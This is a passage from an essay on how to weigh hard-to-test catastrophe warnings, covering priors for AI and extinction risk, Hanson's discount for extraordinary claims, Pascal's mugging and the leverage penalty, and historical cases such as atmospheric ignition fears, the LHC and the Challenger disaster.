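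It may seem that if you expect to be less worried after studying a danger, you should be less worried already. The plankton trial shows why that is wrong. Before the laboratory starts, there is an 87.5% chance of a negative result, which would bring the probability down to 2.3%, and a 12.5% chance of a positive one, which would raise it to 64%. The average is

0.875 × 2.3% + 0.125 × 64% = 10%

Before any test, your probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If a test for a danger would probably be reassuring, the likely small drop in probability is balanced by the unlikely large rise. Somebody who lowers the probability of an untestable danger because a test would probably have been reassuring has left out the chance that the test would have raised it.

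The order in which people rank dangers can still change a good deal. Suppose a listener gives ten unrelated dangers a probability of 10% each, and can test five of them as well as in the plankton trial. There is a 51% chance that all five results are negative, which leaves the five untested dangers at the top of the list. In the other 49% of cases, at least one tested danger rises to 64% and ranks first. Averaged over both cases, the tested dangers are still at 10%, like the untested ones. So a list of worries headed by things nobody can analyse is roughly what one would expect from careful people who had been moderately lucky so far.

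One commenter thought that 10% was too high a starting point. Of the things that first strike this person as possible threats to human survival, about 99% would later look no more than 1% likely. Even if all the rest proved certain to kill everyone, the starting probability could not exceed

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

Garfinkel answered that he meant only the most plausible candidates, and that a probability below 1% would be reasonable for a risk like the collapse of honeybee populations. The commenter's calculation is a good check on a new worry. If your present probability is higher than the average you expect to reach after study, you should lower it now. But that correction applies equally to dangers you can study, so it doesn't support the razor.

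Another commenter pointed out that with enough slot machines, you would eventually find one that you could tell was paying, and could ignore the unmarked one. Garfinkel agreed that his story works only if the list of serious candidates is short. With five marked machines there is a 41% chance that at least one pays, but with fifty it is over 99%. His own list was short enough: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or the exhaustion of resources.

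The same commenter wondered whether people should spend more time on uncertain dangers without fearing them more than other dangers, as some learning algorithms are designed to try the options whose results are least certain. Garfinkel replied that learning about a danger and working to reduce it are often different activities. The point about learning seems right for a case like the coating, where an inexpensive way to run the trial could be very useful to a listener whose estimate is stuck at 10%.

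When nobody can analyse a danger well, its estimated probability depends almost entirely on the prior. Garfinkel suspects that some people who worry about AI start from something like 50%, since they ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. That question makes sense only if one needs evidence to bring the probability down. He starts from a low probability and expects others to give him reasons to raise it. A commenter defended the higher starting point, saying that if people build systems more powerful than humans this century, 50% might not be an unreasonable prior for catastrophe. Evidence about how powerful a technology will be is easier to get than evidence about whether it will kill anyone, and the commenter thought evidence about power was enough to justify a good deal of worry.

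### Thorstad's case for starting low

Thorstad starts from a much lower probability than either. When Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he meant only that it was implausible, and that explaining why takes one "mostly back to priors". For human extinction, he argues that the base rates are low. Many species last for millions of years, and a species that lasts one million years has faced an average risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Pandemics are near the top of many lists of existential risks, yet he could name only one mammal species that a pandemic had wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans are far more numerous, live almost everywhere, can make vaccines, and have crews at sea in submarines.

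Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Thorstad was reluctant to give his own number but has said it would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or roughly 1 in 600.

Base rates of this kind are good evidence about natural causes of extinction, since humans face much the same volcanoes and asteroids as other animals. They are much weaker evidence about engineered pathogens and AI, because no species in the record developed either technology. A critic who makes this objection still needs a prior, and the lack of a relevant record favours neither 10% nor 0.1%. Two people who start from those figures can each call the other's implausible, and the lower figure isn't the default merely because it is more sceptical. Thorstad admits that in such disputes he often doesn't know what to do except tell people that their starting premises are implausible.

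He also complains that the evidence for large existential risks is thin, and wants people to speculate no further than their evidence allows. This is sensible advice, but it is easy to count the lack of evidence twice. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.1% and the arguments for it are weak, its probability stays near 0.1%. Someone who calls the claim implausible and then adds that nobody has produced good evidence for it has given only one reason for disbelief, because the lack of good evidence just leaves the low starting probability roughly unchanged.

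Pierson told Thorstad that true but strange predictions are like needles in a haystack, and that finding them could be important enough to justify the search. Thorstad replied that what matters is how likely a searcher is to recognise a needle, and how likely to mistake hay for one. Suppose one piece in 1,000 is a needle, and a searcher recognises 90% of the needles but also mistakes 5% of the hay for needles. Then only 1.8% of the pieces the searcher brings back are needles. If the searcher mistakes 0.1% of the hay for needles instead, the figure is 47%.

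Lack of feedback is a better argument for the razor than base rates are. People learn to tell real dangers from false alarms by finding out when they were wrong. Where tests are rare, they seldom find out, so they probably raise more false alarms, even when they are sincere.

Pierson suggested that effective altruists had a fairly good record, since they had warned about pandemics before COVID and about AI before most people took an interest. Thorstad answered that they had warned of pandemics and AI severe enough to end humanity or ruin its future, and that nothing of the kind had happened. He is right that COVID doesn't confirm the larger claim. But people who warned that the world was badly prepared for a pandemic were right, which is some evidence that they can recognise a real threat.

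### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad calls the pattern Garfinkel noticed "regression to the inscrutable". He means that effective altruists increasingly put their confidence in the risks we can learn least about from science and evidence. He says they looked at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, found that none was likely to kill everyone, and moved on to future AI and biotechnology, about which nobody has much evidence. He compares this to the boy who cried wolf.

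Pierson objected that the evidence might support exactly this. If researchers can show that asteroids and climate change are unlikely to end humanity but can't show the same for AI, then most of the remaining risk should come from AI, even if the total is small. Thorstad agreed that any substantial near-term existential risk would have to come from exotic sources, but he denied that there is such a risk. He thought that when the more plausible stories failed, people should have lowered their estimates for the exotic ones "pretty heavily, too".

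Whether they should have depends on how the dangers are related. In the earlier example of ten dangers at 10% each, suppose investigators have ruled out the five that were easy to study. If the ten are unrelated, the other five stay at 10%. If the listener somehow knew that exactly one of the ten was real, each of the other five would rise to 20%.

Thorstad's conclusion follows if the ten warnings share a source whose judgement is in doubt. Suppose the listener thinks the source is equally likely to be good or poor, and that 18% of a good source's warnings are true but only 2% of a poor one's. After five of its warnings turn out false, the chance that the source is good falls to 29%, and the probability of each remaining danger falls from 10% to 6.7%. After twenty failures it would be 2.4%. So a run of refuted warnings justifies lowering the probability of those that nobody can test. The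 drop is modest at first, and it comes from the failures of the testable warnings. If investigators had confirmed those warnings, the same reasoning would have raised the probability of the untestable ones.

This may not apply to much of Thorstad's own list. Geologists and astronomers estimated the risks from supervolcanoes and asteroids, so a low figure for asteroids isn't a failed prediction by people who worry about AI. He also credits effective altruists with showing that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. That counts in favour of their judgement, because the conclusion made one of their own causes look less urgent.

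Gibert compared the situation to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If you know that one of fifty sentences is false and have confirmed forty-nine, the last must be false. Without that knowledge, confirming forty-nine gives you a reason to trust the fiftieth. Thorstad agreed, and said that people who move their worry to AI reason as though they know that some catastrophe is coming this century.

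Some of them may be, but Garfinkel's argument does not need the assumption. His worrier keeps the estimate for AI at 10% while the estimates for other dangers fall, and that alone is enough to put AI at the top of the list. Thorstad has a good objection to someone who moves from 10% to 20% because asteroids turned out to be harmless. But if someone has stayed at 10% throughout, he has to argue either that 10% was too high from the start or that the failed warnings came from the same source.

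Thorstad doubts that a single number is the right way to express deep uncertainty. He mentions ranges of probabilities as an alternative, and notes that governments and companies planning fifty or a hundred years ahead often work with scenarios instead. A listener whose range for the coating is 1% to 30% would lower it to roughly 0.2% to 8% after seeing healthy tanks. If nobody can run the trial, the range doesn't change. The listener remains very unsure about the danger, which isn't the same as thinking it unlikely.

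### The claim itself as evidence

So far the listener has treated the coating as a hypothesis and mostly ignored the fact that a chemist is warning about it. Hanson argued in a 2007 blog post, published the week before *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, that an extraordinary claim is often extraordinary evidence in itself. He made the same argument in his paper on the subject. People often give such evidence in ordinary conversation. In an example from *Strong evidence is common*, someone tells you that they can juggle. Most people can't, but you should now be fairly sure that this person can.

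Coin tosses show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a friend tosses a coin twenty times and reads out the result. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million, yet if your friend misreports only one time in 100, you should be 99% sure of the sequence you heard. A mistaken friend could have read out any of a million other sequences, so this exact report would be very improbable if it were false. Twenty heads is as probable as any other sequence, but someone who is joking is more likely to report it. If half of all misreports are of twenty heads and your friend reports twenty heads, the probability that the coin really landed that way is only about 1 in 5,300.

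The two reports differ only in how often people would make them falsely, which was Hanson's concern in the dispute with Yudkowsky. To apply this to the razor, suppose the probability that the coating is dangerous is again 10%, this time before anybody has issued a warning. A careful chemist who gains nothing from alarm would, suppose, give this warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the warning alone raises the probability to 85%, without a trial. A publicity seeker who would give the warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 25% of the time if it were not has a likelihood ratio of 2. That person's warning raises the probability only to 18%.

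If the listener then applies the earlier discount of one third to both, the careful chemist's warning falls to 65% and the publicity seeker's to 6.9%. Who is speaking affects the probability far more than the discount does. The discount may not even be due in the chemist's case. If false warnings are more often hard to test because publicity seekers avoid tests, a listener who already knows that this chemist is not a publicity seeker has no further reason to apply it and should stay at 85%. The size of the discount should therefore depend on what the listener knows about the speaker.

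Difficulty of testing can still count against an honest expert. In Hanson's model, even an honest claimant should settle on an estimate below the raw signal, and further below it the noisier the signal is. A chemist who can't run experiments has a noisier signal than one who can. The listener needn't allow for this if the chemist already has, but a chemist who hasn't will give more false warnings. If the lack of experiments raises the rate of false warnings from 1% to 5%, the likelihood ratio drops from 50 to 10, and the probability of the danger drops from 85% to 53%. This is a real testability discount, and somebody could check it by looking at how often careful chemists have been wrong about harms they couldn't test when they gave the warning.

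## Discounting a claim by the size of its stakes

The testability discount depends on how hard a claim is to check. Hanson has also suggested a discount that depends on how many people a claim says one person can affect. He proposed it in 2007 in response to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about expected value.

A stranger stops you in the street and asks for $5. He says that our world is a computer simulation, that he comes from the world outside it, and that if you pay he will use his powers there to save a googol lives. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, or 1 followed by a hundred zeros. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10³⁰. The expected number of lives you would save by paying is then

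10⁻³⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁷⁰

No charity could do as much with $5, yet almost everybody thinks you should keep the money.

Yudkowsky published the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where the stranger threatens to kill people instead of promising to save them. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer, because for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who rewards atheists, and the infinite rewards cancel. The stakes in the mugging are finite and don't cancel exactly. The stranger might do the opposite of what he says, but people do what they say at least slightly more often than they do the opposite, and with a googol lives at stake, that slight difference is enough to favor giving in to him.

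### Why simplicity doesn't help

A probability of 1 in 10³⁰ may be too generous. One standard way to set priors is a formal version of Occam's razor, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for every bit (binary digit) in its description. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts that halving a claim's prior probability for each bit in its description could deal with a promise to save a googol lives. The stranger's story is short in English, but a full description would have to include the physics of his world and the workings of his mind. If that description takes more than 332 bits, the prior is below 1 in a googol, and the expected number of lives saved is less than one.

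The stranger can then promise a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives. His story would have to take more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits to describe to cancel that number, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But anyone can describe a googolplex in a few words. Suppose the story takes 1,000 bits and the number another 50. The prior is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³¹⁶, and multiplying a googolplex by it removes only 316 of its googol zeros.

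The problem arises even if no stranger ever approaches you. To calculate the expected value of any act, you have to add up what it might do under every hypothesis. Some hypotheses involve numbers that grow much faster than the length of their descriptions, so the sum never converges. LessWrong's reference entry *Pascal's Mugging* cites a proof of this by Peter de Blanc. The proof applies to anyone who gives every computable hypothesis some probability and sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

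One way out is to set such a limit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal being who reached the limit would have no reason to do anything more, while a limit high enough to avoid this would leave people open to Pascal's mugging again. Another is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The essay's counterexample is a man who ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. He would agree to a game in which he wins a penny if a twenty-sided die shows 1 to 19 and loses everything he owns if it shows 20. Lowering his threshold doesn't solve the problem, because his opponent can use a die with more sides.

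### The leverage penalty

In the comments on the 2007 post, Hanson suggested assuming that a random person's claims about their own powers have little correlation with whether large numbers of people really get hurt. He gave no formula. Yudkowsky missed the point at first, but then supported it by arguing that a vast number of people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

A little counting makes this precise. Suppose a universe contains M people, and at most k people can have decisive control over any one person's fate. Then there are at most kM cases of one person controlling another's fate. If a fraction f of the people each control N others, they account for fMN cases, so

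fMN ≤ kM, and therefore f ≤ k/N

*Pascal's Muggle* sets k, the maximum number of people who control any one person's fate, at 100, allowing for up to ten turning points in that fate and up to ten people responsible for each. Whatever k is, someone who knows nothing about their own position should assign a probability of no more than k/N to being one of the people who control N others. In the same way, someone who wakes up blindfolded on a coach with one driver and fifty passengers should start by assigning a 1 in 51 chance to being the driver.

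The prior for the stranger's claim is therefore about q/N, where q covers everything else in his story, such as whether anybody has such powers and whether he is honest. If he then produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, the probability rises to about qL/N as long as it remains small. The expected number of lives saved is

N × qL/N = qL

The result no longer depends on the number the stranger promised. The table shows this for L = 1,000,000 and q = 1/1,000, a value of q that is far too generous to the stranger.

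| Lives promised | Prior | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 50% | 500 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 googol | 1 in 10¹⁰³ | 1 in 10⁹⁷ | 1,000 |

In the first two rows the claim has become believable, so the expected number depends on N as it would for an ordinary promise. Beyond that, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. If he offers only his word, L is not much above 1, and with a realistic q the expected number saved is a tiny fraction of one life. This rule discounts large claims far more heavily than Hanson's model of extraordinary claims, in which the listener divides every claimed severity by the same factor. Under that model, someone who predicts a thousand times as many deaths still raises the estimate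 a thousandfold.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains why the prior should fall exactly in proportion to N. If it falls more slowly, the stranger can always get the money by promising more. If it falls faster, the listener may refuse to pay $20 for one large promise but agree to 2,000 one-cent requests that each come with a small promise, even though the total money and lives are the same.

Yudkowsky adds that the penalty can't replace the preference for simplicity. If, for every whole number N, there were a hypothesis that N lives are at stake, with a prior of 1/N, each would contribute one expected life and the total would be infinite. He therefore keeps both, so the prior also shrinks as N becomes harder to describe.

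### Can evidence overcome the penalty?

In the opening story of *Pascal's Muggle*, you refuse to pay, and the stranger tears open the sky while people in the next street scream. He offers to rearrange the planets and let observatories confirm it, but you still refuse. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the 100 bits you can get from a hundred coin tosses are enough to overcome odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits, which no human could absorb. It would always be more probable that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience.

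Suppose a colleague at your physics institute shows you simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. You calculate that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the equations would give us influence over a googolplex lives. Because you discount claims by the size of their stakes, you tell your colleague that the equations must be wrong. A rule that makes people reject good physics because of what their descendants might do with it is plainly a bad one.

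Yudkowsky, building on Hanson's reasoning, answers that people can learn a great deal about their own position. The person on the coach can check whether they are the driver by feeling for a steering wheel. He then supposes that the galaxies we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. The prior for being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around an ordinary room provides enough evidence, because hardly any of those centuries would contain that view. Being one of the 10,000 people who do most to secure the future is ten million times rarer again, but overcoming that takes only 23 more bits.

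Evidence can change what you do even though no amount of it can make a promise to save a googolplex lives believable. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. If q is close to 1, as Yudkowsky assumes for simplicity, the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion, so you hand over the $5 while still sure that he is lying.

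Yudkowsky preferred this to ignoring the sky, but it made him nervous. He thought that in real life he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again. Someone with sensible priors should almost never see strong evidence for something they had considered impossible, so seeing it is a sign that the priors were bad. The stranger can reply that if you know the open sky would change your mind, you should allow for that now, because your present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later. Suppose you would give his story one chance in 1,000 after seeing the sky open, and the chance of seeing that is 1 in 10¹². Then you should already give the story a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵, which is high enough for his argument to succeed.

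Yudkowsky admitted that refusing at this point was incoherent, and defended it by saying that nobody has the computing power to work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance. This is a weak excuse once somebody has pointed out the consequence, though it is true in general. Yudkowsky called the problem wide open. Hanson commented under the post that Yudkowsky had not misunderstood his suggestion, though he didn't think he had given it much thought at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, and expected that people would soon come up with new scenarios to upset the solution.

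### Objections to the counting argument

Some of those scenarios exploit the assumption that few people can control any one person's fate. One commenter imagined a stranger who runs simulated civilisations one after another and makes the same offer in each. For $5, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion could receive this offer, which makes such influence common enough that the penalty hardly applies.

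*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the argument also fails if there are infinitely many people. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 could control the fates of persons 2 to 11, person 2 those of persons 12 to 21, and so on forever. Everyone would then control the fates of ten others, though no fate would have more than one controller. The same construction works with a googolplex in place of ten. Cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, and it would be odd if the right response to a mugger depended on their findings. Yudkowsky replied that if the problem appears only when infinity is involved, infinity may be the cause.

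The penalty can also make other strange claims more credible. Because it applies to your own influence, you could accept your colleague's equations but doubt that you are one of the few early people on whom the googolplex depends. You might instead be living in one of many simulations of early history that later people run. Yudkowsky argued in a separate comment that moderate evidence for a charity that protects the long-term future would push someone who uses the penalty towards believing they are in a simulation. By his argument, they should then spend money on making the simulations pleasant, for example by paying for better meals at decision theory conferences.

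*Pascal's Muggle* says that the penalty doesn't force anyone to believe they are in a simulation when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰, and treats the simulation question as largely separate. But if simulated copies of your room outnumber the real one by 10²⁰ to 1, a person picked at random is about 10²⁰ times as likely to be looking at it as they would be without simulations. Anyone who uses the counting argument should find that hard to ignore. This is awkward for a rule meant to protect people from wild stories, since the simulation hypothesis is about as hard to test as a claim can be.

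### Large disasters and long futures

An astronomer who forecasts that an asteroid will kill eight billion people is making a claim about an orbit. The claim can be true without anyone being in a special position, so the leverage penalty doesn't change its probability, which depends on evidence from craters and telescopes. The penalty would apply if a caller added that you alone could deflect the asteroid, by sending him $5. Someone who does have great influence can still find it easy to support that claim. If 100 engineers can deflect the asteroid, each is responsible for 80 million lives, but each also has a desk, colleagues and a security pass as evidence that they work on the mission.

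The penalty also doesn't depend on how hard a claim is to test. The stranger's offer to rearrange the planets is an excellent test of his powers, but the prior for his promise is still q/N. So the penalty is a different rule from Hanson's razor, and its derivation doesn't support the razor.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that what we do about global warming may affect trillions of future people, so the penalty implies odds of around a trillion to one against our being able to do anything about it. Those odds would be ridiculous as a final estimate, but as a prior they take only 40 bits of evidence to overcome, which a calendar and a record of carbon emissions easily provide.

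The penalty matters more for arguments that count future generations. If 10⁵⁰ people could live in the future, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ saves an expected 10²⁰ lives, which hardly any other cause can match. Under the leverage penalty, the size of the future no longer strengthens the case for donating by itself, and the person asking for money has to show that the money would make a difference. But nearly all of the improbability comes from our being alive so early in history, and everybody has overwhelming evidence that we are. Yudkowsky can fairly object to a critic who uses the penalty to dismiss a charity while taking it for granted that we are early.

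However, that evidence only distinguishes early people from late ones. The world would look the same to us if humanity were about to die out and there were no late people. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines an argument that uses this limitation. Suppose that 200 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon and 100 trillion if it survives, and that the eight billion alive now are the most important in either case. They make up 4% of all people in the short history and 0.008% in the long one. If you reason as though you were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives, finding yourself among them favours the short history by 500 to 1.

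According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, the paper concludes that either extinction is very likely or we can't affect the risk of it. Either would badly weaken the case for spending everything on the distant future. But many people reject the assumption that you could equally well have been anyone. On a rival view, a history with 500 times as many people is also 500 times as likely to include you, which cancels the shift. Mogensen argues that his version avoids the main flaw of its predecessor, the Doomsday Argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie.

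The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of his arguments and finds important ambiguities in the definition of influence they rely on. A low prior for being influential is therefore in dispute.

### Discounting extraordinary implications

Some people want a broader discount that needs no counting argument. *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, a 2011 LessWrong post by XiXiDu, notes that formal methods of reasoning give absurd advice in cases like Pascal's mugging. It argues that these methods may also fail elsewhere in ways nobody has noticed, so people should discount any conclusion from them that calls for extraordinary actions. XiXiDu was concerned about how much harm would follow if the conclusion were wrong, not how odd it sounded. XiXiDu accepted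 that AI had at least a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, but could not accept that the prospect of colonising a distant supercluster of galaxies made the extinction of most species on Earth unimportant.

The obvious objection is that discounting a claim by its stakes is wishful reasoning, since it lowers the probability of a conclusion because somebody dislikes its consequences. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to name a premise or step they disagree with. Another commenter answered that most people can't find the flaw in a design for a perpetual motion machine but still know that it won't work. But they know this because physicists have thoroughly tested the conservation of energy, and no comparable law rules out conclusions with enormous consequences.

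XiXiDu's better reply was that someone can find every premise of an argument probable and still find its conclusion improbable, as can happen with Hanson's seven assumptions about AI. This is a legitimate reason to doubt a long argument, but it depends on the number of steps and would be just as strong if little were at stake.

Another commenter asked what people should trust instead. If a formal method is more reliable than intuition, its occasional failures are a reason to improve it, not to go back to intuition. XiXiDu admitted to having no answer, but said that people should be cautious about drastic actions and put effort into checking the method that recommends them. This is reasonable advice about how to act, and people can follow it without lowering the probability they assign to a claim.

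Very little of this affects Yudkowsky's own case for working on AI risk, which he says does not rest on tiny probabilities. He rejects multiplying a tiny probability by a huge impact to justify work on an existential risk. He argues that, with several powerful technologies on the way, anyone who finds that a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate should look for one with a better chance.

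Yudkowsky accepts that a single donation may change the odds by very little. If a billion-dollar project has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, each dollar buys one chance in 100 billion, but the project as a whole is an ordinary gamble. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a similar point about pilots, who practise for emergencies that most of them will never face, without anyone calling it a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky and Hanson, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, disagree about whether the danger is probable in the ordinary sense, which the number of future lives at stake can't settle.

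## Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much when reasoning of the same form would also prove something known to be false. The charge against Hanson's razor is that people who apply it must set a warning aside because the danger is extraordinary and nobody can yet test for it. Some dangers that turned out to be real once fitted that description, so people applying the razor would have set those aside too.

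How much this weakens the razor depends on what "set aside" means. If it means treating the danger as unreal, one real danger refutes the razor. If it means only lowering the danger's probability, no single case can refute the razor, because improbable things sometimes happen. A forecaster who gives fifty unrelated warnings a 2% chance each should expect one to come true, and has made a mistake only if many more do.

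### Three fears about physics

In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could get hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. They couldn't test this, because nobody had a bomb yet and, if the fear was right, the test would kill everyone. But they could compare how quickly such a reaction would release energy with how quickly the air would lose it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others did this and found that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air lost it. The first atomic test, Trinity, went ahead three years later.

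Applying the razor would have moved the estimate in the right direction, since the fear was false, but it would have been a poor substitute for the calculation. A physicist who started at 1% and cut that to a third, as in the hull coating example, would still have been left with about a 1 in 300 chance of burning the atmosphere, a risk nobody should accept. The physicists needed a probability very close to zero, and they could get it only from the calculation.

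This fear was testable even though no safe experiment could reproduce the conditions. Physicists can test a claim by calculating from measurements they have already made. A listener who counts only new experiments as tests will apply the razor to dangers that a few people could rule out with such calculations, and may never ask them to try.

The razor does worse on the danger of the bomb itself. Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry* discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article of the same name by J. Harrington. Newspapers had been asking whether the uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. French physicists had just studied a large mass of uranium under water. Each atom that split released neutrons, which could split further atoms, but most of the neutrons moved too fast to do so and the reaction died out. The French team cautioned that this might hold only for their arrangement,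 but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

The samples at Columbia were indeed harmless. But engineers soon learned to build a reactor by slowing the neutrons down, and to build a bomb by using material that fast neutrons can split. In 1940, a warning that uranium could destroy a city was hard to test, because the decisive experiment needed material that only a vast wartime industry could produce. Anyone applying the razor then would have assigned a lower probability to a danger that became real within five years.

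Most of the false comfort in Harrington's article, though, came from people applying the result of a sound experiment to conditions that nobody had tried. Sandberg asks of any such reassurance whether people could change the conditions, whether the result extends smoothly to new ones, and whether the danger depends on the step that seems impossible. He thinks many assurances about AI fail on these questions. He notes that even if AI systems always make things up, people do too and can still be dangerous.

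Fears about particle accelerators are an example of a false alarm. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strange matter. The collider has run for years without harming anyone outside it, so people who discounted the fear were right. Physicists could also check the fear without switching the machine on, since cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Yet physicists had reached the right conclusion before they had good reasons for it. Sandberg observes that they had tended to ignore such fears, and that they needed fairly elaborate arguments to answer them when the public pressed.

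When Sandberg and his co-authors studied the collider, they found a further difficulty: the possibility that a safety argument is mistaken can add more risk than the argument itself estimates. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion if it is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the argument's estimate. Their remedy was to find several independent arguments. If two would both have to be mistaken, the contribution falls to 1 in 10 billion.

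Three cases are too few to show how often hard-to-test warnings are true. Thirty wouldn't be enough either if a critic chose them because the danger was real, since applying the razor means discounting the warning, which is always the wrong adjustment in such cases. To measure the rate, we would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including the many that people have since forgotten.

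### Rules that are nearly always right

The blogger Scott Alexander argues more generally against rules like the razor, calling them "heuristics that almost always work." In his example, a security guard hears noises at night that are almost always the wind, so he stops checking and is right 99.9% of the time. But he is now useless, because his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it.

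Counting correct answers is misleading because some errors cost more than others. Suppose one of 1,000 noises is a robber who would take $10,000. A conscientious guard catches the robber but also calls the police 50 times for nothing, at $20 a call. His 50 errors cost the shop $1,000, while the rock, which never raises an alarm, makes one error that costs $10,000.

Alexander also describes how such rules spread. A queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest advisers sometimes worry about the colour of the lava, and the queen punishes them when nothing happens. She promotes advisers who always tell her that the volcano is quiet. At those odds, there is a 61% chance of no eruption for 500 years, which is long enough for advisers who never look at the lava to replace the honest ones.

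Advisers like these also make listeners overconfident. Someone who is already 99.9% sure that a volcano won't erupt may hear ten of them agree and become 99.999% sure, which treats their agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. If all ten are applying the rule that the listener started from, their agreement adds no evidence. Likewise, a listener who has already applied the razor to a catastrophe claim should not lower its probability again on hearing that experts reject it because it is hard to test.

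A record of only false alarms is especially misleading for human extinction. Every past warning that humanity was about to die out has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to notice. People can count how many warnings of lesser disasters came true, because those disasters leave survivors.

The guard's 99.9% may still be the right probability, and he should go on thinking that each noise is probably the wind. His mistake is to stop checking, and a defender of the razor can say that it doesn't require this. Discounting a claim lowers its probability without ruling it out. Setting the probability to exactly zero would dismiss the claim permanently, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A listener who has lowered their probability from 10% to 3.6% can still change their mind when the lava changes colour.

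This defence works, but a discount mild enough to have been harmless in 1940 can't settle whether a danger deserves attention, which is much of what people want from the razor. Someone who gave the uranium bomb a 3.6% chance that year should still have wanted the experiments to continue and somebody to plan for a positive result.

### Is safety any easier to test?

The claim that something is safe can be as hard to test as the claim that it is dangerous. For the hull coating that existed only as a design, the listener put the chance of danger at 10% and so the chance of safety at 90%. Nobody could test either claim. If the listener cut both to a third for that reason, they would fall to 3.3% and 30%, which add up to only about 33%. Scaling them back up to total 100% gives 10% and 90% again. The razor has an effect only if there is a reason to discount warnings more than reassurances.

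One possible reason is that people gain attention by warning of disasters, as in Hanson's model. But people who offer reassurance often have money or a schedule at stake. Price recalls the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a cold night impaired the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had foreseen trouble with the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected.

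NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked NASA's engineers and got answers of about 1 in 100. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the flight record favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Checking that figure by flying would have taken some 270 years of daily launches, during which NASA would expect to lose about one shuttle if the managers were right.

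The engineers' warning was much easier to check, because someone can chill a seal and see whether it still works. Someone applying the razor evenly would have discounted the reassurance but not the warning.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a colleague of Hanson's, offers a better reason for treating the two sides differently. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything somehow holds together, so people who keep thinking about AI talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, a vivid story of catastrophe is weaker evidence than it feels, and people should discount its persuasiveness even when the story is their own. How much to discount it is unclear, since some people find it just as easy to imagine life going on as usual.

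### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen's point about pessimism was part of a broader case for going ahead with AI. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

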